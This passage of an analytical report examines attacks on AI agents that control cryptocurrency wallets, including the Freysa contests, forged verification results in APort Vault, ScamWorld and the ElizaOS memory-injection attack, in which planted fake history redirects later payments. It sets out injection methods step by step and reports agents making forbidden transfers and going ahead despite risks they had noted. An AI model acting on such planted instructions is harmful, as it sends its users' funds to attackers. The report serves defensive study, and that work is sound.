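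A more serious fault was that a single model had to recognise every attack. It read the attacker's message, interpreted the rule and decided whether to release the money, so one mistake was enough to lose all of it. Alea Research describes a second layer in Freysa, a "guardian angel" that filters out manipulative messages, but does not specify which games used it. If the first game used this filter, it failed to block message 482.

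In PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say*, Seth Geftic of the security company Huntress suggested that an AI system should pass withdrawals to a human, and Alexandr Sharilov of CoinDataFlow wanted both AI systems and human reviewers to approve payments. A person who saw a request to donate $100 next to a proposed payment of $47,000 would very likely have noticed the mismatch. The financial team described in the prompt was imaginary, but a real one could have done this job if it had checked decisions before carrying them out.

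The third fault was that no code compared the payment with the reason for it. Suppose the developers had required the model to state a direction, a recipient and an amount with every call, and had put these lines in front of the payment:

```
if direction == "incoming":             stop, send nothing
if recipient not in approved_addresses: stop, send nothing
if amount > spending_limit:             stop, send nothing
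```

After reading message 482, the model would presumably have entered "incoming" and $100. The first line would then have stopped the payout, because a deposit requires no payment. But this check relies on what the model enters, so a player who knew about it could write a different message that led the model to enter "outgoing".

The other two lines do not depend on the model's understanding. If p0pular.eth's address is not on the list, the payment fails however convincing the message is, as long as the model cannot edit the list. A $100 limit on each payment would have kept the loss to $100, although the program would also need a daily limit to stop players from repeating the trick. For a rule as absolute as "never release the funds", it is even simpler to give the model no payment function.

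A later contest tried a design with such a check. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a simulated bank where players tried to make a payment agent send money to recipients outside its policy. At the top level, which had a $5,000 prize, an authorisation layer checked the payments. The researchers recorded 853 attacks at that level, and none produced a forbidden payment. The model may have refused many of these attacks by itself, so the researchers replayed them without the layer to see how much it had contributed.

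Freysa's developers had a good reason to leave such checks out, because they were selling chances to break the rule. With an approved list in the contract, no message could have won, and they would have been charging players up to $4,500 for nothing. One player argued in a failed message that the experiment would be invalid if success was impossible. According to Starlog, the project's own description said that security researchers routinely break system prompts, which suggests that the developers expected somebody to win.

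The payout was therefore a prize awarded under the rules, not a theft. *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classifies it as an "unauthorized transfer of real funds" and as harm to property. The entry is right that the model did what its instructions forbade, but the operators had promised the pool to whoever could get it to do so, and the losing players had paid their fees knowing that someone else might win.

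## What did the later Freysa games show, and how far do the results generalise?

After p0pular.eth won the first game, Freysa's developers ran five more between December 2024 and March 2025. The second game repeated the original task, but the next four changed what players had to do and how they could win, so the six results are not repeats of one experiment.

| Round | Task | New defence or restriction | Prize | Attempts | How players won |
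|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second game | Get Freysa to release the pool | Unspecified safeguards | $12,920 | No count reported; probably over 700 | Role-play that displaced the agent's instructions |
| "I love you" game | Get Freysa to say "I love you" | A guardian model; prompt hidden at first | $20,843 | No count reported | A patient, affectionate conversation |
| Meme Engine | Submit the best meme entry | Scoring rules hidden | $15,632 | No count reported | A test command |
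| Encyclopedia Galactica | Submit essential knowledge | Scoring rules hidden | $6,842 | 880 interactions by 145 players | Apparently by scoring well |
| AI twins | Build an influential AI twin | People could not post; hardware isolation | Over $200,000 | More than 1,200 twins | Points for influence and activity |

onchainlu and Alea Research give the same prizes for the first four of these rounds. The Block confirms the first two to the cent, as $12,920.08 and $20,843.04. The other two are less certain. When The Block's article appeared, those contests were still running, with about $5,500 and $4,400 in their pools, and onchainlu and Alea Research may both have taken the final totals from Freysa's website. The payout transactions on Base would settle the question, but neither source cites them.

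### Cheaper messages in the second game

The developers cut the maximum fee from $4,500 to $20 for the second game because the cost had scared people away, according to answers they passed on to The Block. At the second game's final pool size, a $20 message needed about a 0.15% chance of winning to break even, compared with about 0.9% at the end of the first game.

The fees also give a rough minimum for the number of attempts. Seventy per cent of each fee went into the pool, so a message added at most $14. Players must have sent at least 923 messages if the pool started empty, or at least 709 if it started at $3,000, like the first game's. Either way, the second game took more messages than the first.

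The Block reports only that the winner used a method similar to p0pular.eth's. Plisio's *Freysa AI Explained* (2026), an article by a cryptocurrency payment company, describes a player who filled the conversation with role-play messages until the model treated the new context as an update to its instructions. This is plausible if the model again received recent messages with each new one, because a player who wrote most of them would control much of its input. The lower fee also made the method affordable. Ten messages cost at most $200, compared with over $4,000 at the end of the first game. But Plisio is not a very reliable source. For example, it says the third game ran into January 2025, although The Block had already reported the result in December.

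### The guardian model

In the third game, a player had to make Freysa say "I love you" in a conversation of five messages. The developers hid the system prompt at first and revealed it over seven days. They put 80% of the fees into the prize pool and capped each fee at $200. At the launch, Anh Vũ reported in *Strange AI flirting contest with thousands of dollars in prizes* that the prize could range from $3,000 to tens of thousands of dollars.

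The developers also added a second model, the "guardian angel", to review each message for signs of manipulation. Best of AI, a site that summarises technology news, reports that they introduced it for this game. Whoever sent message 482 in the first game therefore probably had to deceive only one model. According to Alea Research, the guardian also compares replies with earlier ones and checks that actions fit Freysa's directives. Plisio adds that it is smaller and faster than the main model and reads messages before Freysa does.

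According to Alea Research, the winner patiently built a connection through subtle exchanges instead of demanding a declaration of love. Freysa reportedly replied, "In you, I've found what my existence has been waiting for." None of these accounts includes the guardian's verdicts, so any explanation of how the winner got past it is partly a guess. The messages probably did not look like an attack. A filter can check for false administrator sessions or orders to ignore instructions, but an affectionate conversation contains neither. The guardian also had to let through some attempts to evoke love, or nobody could have played.

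A payment agent has the same difficulty, since honest customers ask for money too. A filter would make the agent useless if it blocked every payment request, but if it blocks only suspicious ones, it can miss a fraudulent invoice that looks ordinary. The second model may also make the same mistake as the first.

### A test command and a society of AI twins

Players of the Meme Engine submitted entries to the "most improbable meme guide in the galaxy", and the entry with the highest "memetic resonance" was to win the whole pool. According to Alea Research, the winner instead submitted "RUBBER DUCKY SQUEAK SQUEAK" as a system command, which triggered Freysa's test framework. Developers use test commands to skip a program's normal steps while checking it, and should disable them before releasing the program to the public.

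If the command was left over in the software, nobody persuaded the model of anything, and the developers needed to delete the command rather than make the model more sceptical. Or there may have been no such command, and the scoring model accepted an official-sounding phrase, which would be prompt injection. Alea Research calls the win a technical exploit but does not show the code. Plisio reports several winners, which contradicts both Alea Research and The Block's account of the rules, which said one player would take everything.

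In Encyclopedia Galactica, players were asked to contribute to a "grand repository of essential knowledge". Plisio gives the figures for players and interactions and again reports several winners. onchainlu counts the prize among Freysa's bounties for finding AI vulnerabilities. But a prize for a good entry is evidence of a vulnerability only if the winner cheated, and onchainlu reports no cheating.

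The last round opened on 22 February 2025 and was to run for 18 days. Players could pay 0.1 ETH, later 0.09 ETH, to create an AI "twin" that talked to other twins on a private social network. According to Bankless' *Freysa Act IV*, written partway through the round, twins earned points by influencing their peers, voting in polls, claiming a daily allowance and referring new players. Well-known people in cryptocurrency took an early lead because they could refer many others.

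People could not post on the network, so they tried to steer their twins by editing the profiles. Some believed that a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had broken in, but Freysa did not confirm this. Each twin's actions and wallet ran through a TEE, but the rules of the game could still change. Partway through, the polls switched from rewarding the majority answer to rewarding the minority one. The contest was about influence, not about emptying another twin's wallet, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent can guard money.

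### Real money but no comparison

The games had some advantages over laboratory tests. Players could win thousands of dollars, so they had good reason to try hard, and when the goal was to make the agent pay, nobody had to judge whether an attack had succeeded. The first game's prompt and code were public, and one win was enough to show that a determined stranger could get a model to break a clear written rule when nothing else protected the money.

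Seth Geftic of Huntress, which sells security products, told PYMNTS that the first game taught nothing new because AI systems used in finance have safeguards that would have stopped the attack. His claim that the winner asked the model to ignore all previous instructions does not match the log. If he is right about the safeguards, those systems are safer than Freysa was, but their models may be just as easy to deceive.

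The games cannot measure how often models fail. Players volunteered, and people who enjoy breaking AI systems are probably better at it than ordinary customers. Professional thieves may be better still, but might not be interested in a $20,000 prize. The rules also invited players to beat the AI, so they could attack openly and share ideas without fear of prosecution.

The developers changed the task, the fees and the defences at the same time. They never ran the third game without the guardian, so nobody can tell how many of the messages it blocked would have deceived Freysa. Freysa's answers, passed on to The Block, include the claim that it becomes more resistant to manipulation as it evolves. Lower fee caps made the prize pools grow more slowly in the second and third games, so the smaller prizes are not clear evidence against that claim.

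Even for the first game alone, one success in 482 paid attempts is not a failure rate, because the game stopped at the first success and so could never have more than one. The only information is the number of attempts it took, and a single such count gives a very imprecise estimate. If every message had the same chance of winning and no message affected another, a first win at message 482 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any chance from about 0.005% to 0.76%, a more than hundredfold range.

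Some messages were better than others, and the attempts were not independent, because players could learn from earlier failures and the model's input included some of the same history. The figure of one in 482 comes from one group of players sending one series of messages to one model, so a company using the same model could see a much higher or lower rate.

### Attacks on current models

*APort Vault* provides the comparison that the Freysa games lack. Uchi Uchibeke replayed 4,371 messages from the simulated-bank contest on fourteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without an authorisation layer that checked payments. The models received each attack once as the final message alone and once as the full conversation, although the full-conversation results are incomplete for three models.

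At the three levels where the bank's policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models without the layer made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 trials, or 0.18%. With the layer, they made none in 69,297.

At the contest's top level, the models paid in 24% of trials without the layer. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because the prompt at that level instructed the model to call the transfer tool and stated that a guard would intercept the payment.

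The 0.18% average covers attacks with very different success rates. The 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of 790 contest sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. One group of attackers forged a result from the bank's verification tool to make it appear that the model had already checked the recipient. In full conversations, this trick produced forbidden payments in 111 of 1,441 trials, or 7.7%. Like message 482, it gave the model a false fact instead of asking for an exception.

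The forged result worked on seven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, but not on GPT-6 Astra or any of the Claude or Gemini models. No attack at these three levels worked on more than five of the fourteen models. A developer could therefore often avoid a known attack by switching models, but a different attack might work on the new one. Some of Astra's resistance may come from an input filter, which blocked 538 of its trials before the message reached the model.

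Five of the fourteen models made no forbidden payments at these levels, but people wrote the attacks for the original contest and could not adapt them to each model, as a thief could. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the authorisation layer, so he benefits if developers conclude that a model alone is not enough. However, he has released most of the data, and the count of forbidden payments comes from the transfers, not from his judgement.

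*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested agents that operated a wallet on a local blockchain. Six of its ten tasks contained an injection in material such as an invoice, a governance post or a tool's output. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku each tried every task once. Opus resisted five of the six injections and Haiku resisted three. Haiku reported that it tried to follow two others, a giveaway designed to drain the wallet and a request to transfer ownership, before a safety filter stopped it. Both models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service for moving tokens between blockchains) that they had found in documentation.

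Six tasks with one run per model are too few to give a reliable rate. The researchers also told the agents that the blockchain was a test, which may have made them more careful. The fake bridge is still a useful example because a second model, such as Freysa's guardian, might not have caught it. In a scripted version of the attack, two versions of a language-model judge also approved the deposit.

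Fraud can succeed against agents without hidden instructions. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks to complete on them, such as opening an investment or booking a rental. The agents had one attempt per task, with up to 60 actions. The rate at which they took the harmful final step in scam tasks ranged from 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the models tested were their makers' cheaper ones, so the best models might do better.

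The agents were much better at protecting secrets than money. They went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a wallet. Among the scams closest to cryptocurrency fraud, the rates were 4% to 17% for sites that tried to drain a wallet or obtain dangerous permissions, and 11% to 58% for investment fraud. One agent continued with an investment that promised a total return of 8,000% after 450 days. Another paid 200 roubles to release a withdrawal of 100 roubles.

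In 45% of the cases where agents were deceived, they mentioned a specific risk and then went ahead anyway, usually citing the user's request as permission. When Wu and colleagues instead asked them whether the websites were scams, they identified 97% correctly. A one-sentence warning to check for scams cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points in the three models that received it, but also reduced task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. However, Wu and colleagues had made sure that a warning sign was visible before each final step, and a real fraudster would try to hide it.

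*When Hallucination Costs Millions* (2025), an earlier benchmark of cryptocurrency knowledge and research, found that the best of 17 models answered 67.4% of questions correctly with tools, compared with 80% for people. The models often chose unreliable web searches over specialised blockchain tools. Those scores are a year old, and the benchmark did not test payments. In ScamWorld, however, two current models were allowed to consult other websites but never did so in 100 trials.

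None of these tests used message 482, so they do not directly measure how much models have improved since the first Freysa game. Most attacks on current models fail, but enough succeed that a model should not guard a valuable wallet alone.

### How a small risk accumulates

Suppose an agent makes a forbidden payment in 0.1% of attacks, or one in a thousand. It survives a single attack with probability 0.999. If every attack has the same chance of success and the outcomes are independent, it survives 1,000 attacks with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.368. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is therefore 63.2%. In general, for a failure rate *p* and *n* attacks,

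chance of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate per attack | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks | 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

An agent that receives 50 hostile messages a day will have received 1,000 in less than three weeks. A model that is ten times more reliable can face only about ten times as many attacks at the same overall risk, and attackers can automate their messages.

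The independence assumption is rarely true. If a thousand people send the same message and the model always rejects it, the last 999 attempts add no risk, so the formula overstates the danger. It understates the danger if attackers learn from each refusal or share a message that works.

A model that makes no forbidden payments in 790 independent sessions could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.38% per session, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would have about a 98% chance of making at least one forbidden payment in 1,000 sessions. To keep the chance of any forbidden payment below 1% over 10,000 attacks, the failure rate would have to be about one in a million, and confirming that rate would take about three million independent attacks without a failure. The whole APort Vault replay had 225,964 completed trials, and many of them repeated the same attacks on different models.

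## Can an attacker steer the wallet without persuading the agent directly?

An attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory and wait for an honest user to order a payment, whereas in the first Freysa game the player who deceived the agent also asked for the money. Researchers at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, who call this method memory injection, used it on an ElizaOS agent in March 2025. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) give the fuller account of the attack in *AI Agents in Cryptoland*. Their version for the 2026 Financial Cryptography conference, *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, measures how often such attacks work.

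### Four inputs and one decision

Patlan and colleagues call everything an agent uses to choose its next action its context. At step *t*, the context is

c(t) = (p, d, k, h)

Here *p* is the user's request, *d* is outside data such as web pages and prices, *k* is the fixed knowledge and policy that the developer supplies, and *h* is the stored history. The model assigns a probability to every possible action given the whole context, and the agent takes the most probable one. An attacker can therefore change the action without touching the request. If an honest user asks the agent to pay Bob and the attacker has added a false record δ to the history, the context becomes

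c* = (p, d, k, h + δ)

The request is the same as before, but the most probable action may now be a payment to the attacker.

Different people can influence each part of the agent's context. Anyone allowed to talk to the agent can write a request, as the Freysa players did. Anyone who publishes something the agent reads can influence the outside data, even without hiding an instruction in it. For example, Patlan and colleagues describe a fraudster who uses many fake accounts to praise a token so that a trading agent buys it at an inflated price.

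The fixed instructions are harder for a stranger to change, because that normally requires access to the agent's files or server. But Patlan and colleagues cite a hack of the agent platform Virtuals in which the hackers altered character files so that bots promoted fraudulent tokens.

An intruder can change the agent's memory by editing the database, and an ordinary user can do it by sending a message that the agent's own software stores. Sending a message requires no special access, and the agent doesn't have to react to it at the time. The study assumes that the agent's developer is honest and has set the agent up carefully.

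### A false record on Discord, a payment on X

The researchers started with a simpler attack. They gave an ElizaOS agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet, and told it to answer replies to its posts. One reply asked it to send 0.001 ETH to "my other account". The agent sent it, first on Sepolia, a test network whose ether has no value, and then on Ethereum's main network. The second transfer, worth a few dollars at most, is the only payment of real money in the study. The attack worked without a false memory or clever story because nothing in the software stopped a stranger from ordering a payment.

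Next, the researchers marked outside text as data and told the model not to follow harmful instructions in it. This stopped the basic attack, but not if the bot's owner had recently made a legitimate payment through another channel. ElizaOS stored that payment in its shared history and showed it to the model when the stranger's request arrived on X. The request then resembled something the agent had already done, even though the attacker had not planted anything, and none of the prompt-based defences the researchers tried on X blocked it.

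For the memory injection, a researcher sent the agent one long message on Discord. It began with thanks and ended with a question about flowers, and the text between them imitated the format in which ElizaOS presents past conversations to the model. In this invented history, an administrator ordered the agent to send all payments to one address, and the agent agreed and carried out an example. The real agent answered only the question about flowers, but ElizaOS stored the entire message.

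About a minute later, another account asked the agent on X to send 0.001 ETH on Sepolia to a particular address. ElizaOS retrieved the recent history, which its Discord and X clients shared, and the agent sent the ether to the attacker's address instead. A filter that inspected the request on X would have found nothing wrong. The forgery worked because the model received the history as plain text, with a name and a short identifier before each line. Anyone could type lines in that format, and neither ElizaOS nor the model checked who had written them.

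The user on X had no warning before ordering the payment. The agent's public reply then made the attack easy to see, because it named the attacker's address and insisted in capital letters that it was the right one, as the planted text had told it to. But the agent didn't wait for an answer, and it reported a successful transfer within half a minute.

A diagram in the conference paper shows a stealthier attack, in which the agent tells a user that it is copying a trade but not that it is using 50x leverage. The live test doesn't show whether such an attack would have worked. The agent may even have helped the attack in the test by repeating the address, since ElizaOS's sample transfer code takes the recipient from recent messages, which could include the agent's own reply.

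The researchers also tested the other way into the memory, using an agent that makes transfers on Cosmos, a group of connected blockchains. Again on a test network, they wrote a false instruction directly into the agent's database, and the next transfer went to the attacker's address. A real attacker would first have to break into the database, but could then leave an instruction that has no effect until somebody orders a transfer. None of these attacks required the private key.

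### How often false memories worked

To measure success rates, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark with 166 tasks and 685 attack cases. Thirty-two tasks involve basic operations such as transfers, 94 involve trading, and 40 involve digital collectibles or votes in organisations run by token holders. It runs in a simulated environment and checks what changed there, for example whether money moved to the wrong account.

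The main comparison used the 135 multi-step tasks, with 564 attack cases. The researchers put the same harmful instruction either in data returned by a tool, inside a note presented as coming from the user (prompt injection), or in a summary of the agent's supposed past plans and actions (memory injection). The table combines their results across the three areas and three system prompts.

| Model | Prompt injection succeeded | Memory injection succeeded |
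|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1% | 55% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted almost all of the prompt injections but still acted on more than half of the false memories. Testing it only with prompt injections would have made it seem much safer than it was.

In one logged attack, the user asked GPT-4o to double the size of the last trade and buy that much ether. The attacker had planted a memory claiming that a security policy required the agent to sell 5 ETH first and send the proceeds to a safe account. The agent sold the 5 ETH for the attacker's benefit, bought the 6 ETH the user had requested, and reported both transactions, even though its system prompt included a warning about risky information in memory.

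Patlan and colleagues think false memories succeed because they look like instructions the model has already accepted. The design of the test may also explain part of the gap. In the logged attack, the memory arrived in a message labelled as coming from the user, while the prompt injections arrived in tool output. Developers often train models to give users more authority than tool output, so the label alone could have made the memory more convincing. Running the same memories under a different label would show whether it did.

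The rates also apply only when the false record is already in memory and the software retrieves it. A real attacker has to make both happen first. The Discord test shows that this was possible in ElizaOS, but not how often it would work.

The problem also affects agents that don't handle cryptocurrency. Patlan and colleagues tried to make Browser-Use, an open-source web-browsing agent, send a user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site. Without defences, both kinds of injection succeeded more than 80% of the time. Warnings in the prompt stopped most of the prompt injections, but a single false record in the history still worked in some cases. The test had only nine tasks, so the results are rough at best.

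All four models in CrAIBench date from early 2025 or before, so their rates should not be applied to current models. The closest evidence on newer models comes from the APort Vault replay, where forged verification results never worked on GPT-6 Astra or any of the Claude or Gemini models. The best current models therefore seem much better at rejecting false claims about what has already happened. But those forgeries appeared in the attacker's own conversation, where a model has reason to be suspicious. The replay did not test records that one user plants and the software later retrieves for another.

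### Warnings, filters and retraining

CrAIBench used three system prompts, all of which marked retrieved text as data. The first added no specific defence. The second told the agent to be suspicious of its memory and of instructions in outside data. The third required the agent to show the user the details of each transaction and wait for explicit confirmation. The table gives the combined results for all four models.

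| System prompt | Prompt injection succeeded | Memory injection succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Security warning | 25% | 71% | 87% |
| Confirmation required | 9% | 49% | 35% |

The security warning is worth including because it barely reduced task completion, but most memory injections still worked. Requiring confirmation was less effective than the results suggest, since some attacks failed only because the agents were doing less overall. They also completed far fewer legitimate tasks under that prompt, presumably because they stopped to ask for confirmation and no user was there to answer.

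Even a real user might not catch the error. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, D'Oleire Uquillas's summary for Princeton's AI Lab, explains that an agent can ask for permission and still offer the attacker's address as the default. The confirmation then protects only users who check the address against the one they intended. An agent that follows a false memory may also skip the request for permission, because the rule to ask is only an instruction to the model.

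Patlan and colleagues also tested three programs that scan text for prompt injections, with GPT-4o as the agent. Meta's PromptGuard 2 did best but missed about half of the false memories. ProtectAI's detector did slightly worse. DataSentinel barely reduced the attacks and raised false alarms on 40% of ordinary user tasks. Such programs look for orders to the model, so they can miss an order written as a description of a past event.

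Retraining the model worked much better. The researchers took Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and trained it on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories attached and 3,000 ordinary requests. Each example included a short piece of reasoning that led to the right tool call. They then tested it on 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks:

| Version of the model | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
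|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 44.6% | 83.9% |
| With a security prompt | 55.4% | 19.0% | 83.9% |
| Retrained | 1.7% | 85.1% | 87.1% |

Retraining without the reasoning reduced the attack success rate only to about 8.3%. Training only on attacks, with no ordinary requests, lowered the completion rate for honest tasks to about 80%.

These gains are impressive, but the test was easier than the main benchmark. Each task took a single step, and nobody designed new attacks against the retrained model. D'Oleire Uquillas also notes that it is unclear whether the improvement would hold in more complex situations. A rate of 1.7% is still too high for a valuable wallet that attackers can target repeatedly.

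### What ElizaOS changed afterwards

ElizaOS has since added ways to separate different users' memories. In draft posts from November 2025, eight months after the demonstration, ElizaOS (2025) describes a feature called row-level security as already shipped. With this feature, the PostgreSQL database itself limits which records each user's queries can return. This is safer than relying on programmers to restrict every query, because one forgotten restriction would expose other users' data.

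Under the rules ElizaOS describes, users can retrieve only their own memories, but everyone in a chat room can see that room's messages and logs. The developers present the wider project as a way to prevent data leaks, so their main aim seems to have been privacy. The rules would also have blocked the attack across platforms if the runtime applied them when assembling the model's input. The forged history would have stayed in the Discord room because the user on X was not a participant there.

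The rules give much less protection within a room. If an attacker and a victim talk to the agent in the same group chat, both can access the room's messages, and the agent may use the attacker's message when it handles the victim's payment. In the live test, the planted record redirected a payment ordered on Discord as well as the one on X, but the account that ordered the Discord payment had also planted the record.

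ElizaOS's *Issue Triage* (2026), an automatically generated list of problems in the code, describes a bug in another relevant setting, ALLOW_MEMORY_SOURCE_IDS. The name suggests that an operator can list the sources from which the agent may store memories. A change merged in April 2026 meant that, with the setting on, the software silently failed to save the agent's decisions to ignore a message. An operator investigating an attack might need those records to work out which messages the agent had rejected. The list rated the effect on users as high, but three days after the merge nobody had opened an issue to track the bug.

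### Which remedies would have stopped the payment?

Patlan and colleagues call for memory systems that isolate users and check the origin and integrity of each record. They also discuss checking recipients in code. The table applies these ideas to three of their attacks. It also includes a check they do not propose, which compares the recipient in the tool call with the address in the user's request.

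| Remedy | False record on Discord, payment on X | Stranger's request after a real payment by the owner | False record written into the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memories for each user | Stops it | Removes the misleading history, but the model must still refuse | Fails if the intruder files the record under the victim's name |
| Recorded origin of each memory | Stops it if code keeps other people's records out of payment decisions | Fails, because the record is genuine | Fails if the intruder can forge the origin too |
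| Recipient compared with the request | Stops it | Fails, because the stranger supplied the address | Stops it |
| Fixed list of approved recipients | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the intruder cannot edit the list |

Separating memories makes an agent less useful to a group. Patlan and colleagues explain that organisations run by token holders want an agent that remembers earlier debates and reminds members of past decisions. The agent could not do this if each member had a private memory. Shared memory also has a small security benefit, because ElizaOS stores failed attacks, which can help the model refuse the same message later. A compromise would be to share memories for conversation but use only the paying user's records for payments. The agent would still have to recognise when accounts on Discord and X belong to the same person, or it would forget that person's preferences on each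 new platform.

Recording where each memory came from preserves more of the shared history. The database could show that the supposed administrator's order, the agent's agreement and the example payment all came from one Discord user's message. Giving the model this information might make it more likely to reject the order, but it could still make the wrong choice. Protection is stronger if ordinary code removes other people's records before the model fills in the payment details, but the agent could then no longer use a colleague's message to look up where to send an invoice payment. To protect against someone who can edit the database, the software would also have to sign each record with a key stored elsewhere.

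The simplest way to prevent the demonstrated theft would have been to check that the recipient in the tool call matched the one in the user's request. The user on X had typed one address, but the tool call contained another. A few lines of code could have detected the mismatch and blocked the payment, regardless of what was in the agent's memory. Unlike a fixed list of approved recipients, this check lets users pay new recipients without approving them first.

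The comparison only works if the user types the address. If the user writes "pay Bob the usual amount", the agent has to look up the address in its memory or contacts, where an attacker may have changed it. The comparison also doesn't cover other details of a transaction. To prevent the attack in the conference paper's diagram, the code would have to compare the leverage with the user's request, and many users would not have mentioned leverage.

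Patlan and colleagues object that fixed lists are impractical for people who often deal with new addresses. They also suggest confirmation through a separate channel, such as email or a phone notification, but consider it a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. They would rather train models to understand their financial responsibilities, as an auditor or finance officer does. Better training would reduce how often the other checks are needed, but the model that the attacker is trying to deceive would still make the final decision.

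In the study's only theft of real ether, a stranger on X openly asked for the money and gave the right address for receiving it, so better memory would not have prevented the payment. To stop it, the software would have had to check whether the person giving the order was allowed to spend from the wallet.

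## How much money do agents handle, and how has it been lost?

Most payments that analysts attribute to AI agents are worth a few cents, but some agents hold far larger sums. The best records of these payments come from x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025 to let software pay for web requests in stablecoins. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that a foundation for the protocol launched in July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

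### Paying for a web request

Hodge (2026) explains how an agent pays a server in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs. Suppose an agent requests a share price from a server that charges one cent. The server replies with the charge, and the agent's software signs an authorisation for one cent and repeats the request with the authorisation attached. A service called a facilitator then verifies the authorisation, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

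The agent therefore needs USDC but no ether. It also doesn't need an account with the seller or an API key (a password that a service issues to programs), according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. The facilitator checks only that the payment is valid. Nobody reviews the purchase between the agent's signature and the settlement, so any check on what the agent is buying has to happen before it signs.

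### 138 million small payments

Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain records, counted about 1,500 x402 payments on Base by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) attributes the count to a Chainalysis report of 14 October on North America. According to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, more than 87% of the payments were for between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, and payments of one to ten cents were the most common. Card fees can exceed the price of such a purchase.

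Chainalysis also found that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 89% of the wallets first funded in the second quarter of 2026 received more money within 30 days, compared with 71% of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis takes this as a sign of regular use, but it included only wallets that had made payments on at least two different days, which leaves out most one-off experiments.

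Payment counts do not yet show the "exponential" growth that Eric Jardine, the company's head of research, told Fortune was likely. Crowdfund Insider reports that total payments on Base passed 100 million within about three quarters, and that growth slowed in early 2026. The total has since risen by less than 40 million, so the pace of payments has either stayed about the same or fallen.

The number of payments is a poor guide to the amount of money. The table gives three analysts' totals for each, and the averages are calculated from those totals. It also includes the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), the rival standard by Stripe and Tempo. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* covers both protocols, and COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports figures from the data company Allium.

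| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Visa | x402 since May 2025, adjusted volume | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Visa | MPP, first few weeks from mid-March 2026 | 115,000 | $25,000 | 22 cents |
| COINTURK | Agent payments on blockchains, third quarter of 2026 | 68.3 million | $3.7 million | 5 cents |

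The totals differ partly because they cover different periods and networks. Visa's adjustment presumably removes transfers that look artificial. A few large payments can also raise an average well above the typical amount.

Agents that shop for consumers at ordinary online stores spend much more per order. COINTURK reports that agents' orders on the network of the company Forter averaged $221 over the Thanksgiving weekend, about 4,000 times the average blockchain payment in Allium's data.

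### How many of the buyers are agents?

A payment record shows the addresses, amount and time, but not what kind of program made the request. A script that buys the same weather report every hour leaves the same record as a language model that has decided to buy it. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the documentation for a blockchain dataset, also puts "AI agents and automated services" in one category. PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto's Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) notes that the scale of truly autonomous commerce is harder to establish than the headline counts suggest.

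Hodge tried to estimate it. He first removed addresses that paid themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This cut the $52.7 million to $25.62 million. He then applied two tests to the remaining payers. The permissive test accepted any payer whose payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required the payer to meet those conditions for months and either appear in a public registry of agents or buy from more than one seller.

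By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened value, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. The true figure could lie outside this range. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price would count as a script. A script that buys services at varying prices could also count as an agent, and the screening may have removed some genuine purchases from small sellers. Still, most of the money moved through x402 is poor evidence of what AI agents spend.

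Much of the volume was not ordinary trade either. In late 2025, a large part of the volume on Base seemed to come from people creating speculative tokens. In the first half of 2026, most of it went to a single payment contract. AI services became prominent again only in mid-2026.

Even an accurate count of x402 payments would not show how much money agents hold. According to COINTURK, Lincoln Murr, who heads AI products at Coinbase, said the main obstacle to growth is that agents lack funded wallets. Some agents, however, hold enough to make a single mistake expensive. Hodge estimates that the agents he could identify spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month, and the market-commentary bot aixbt lost about $100,000 in one attack.

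### aixbt: an intruder in the control panel

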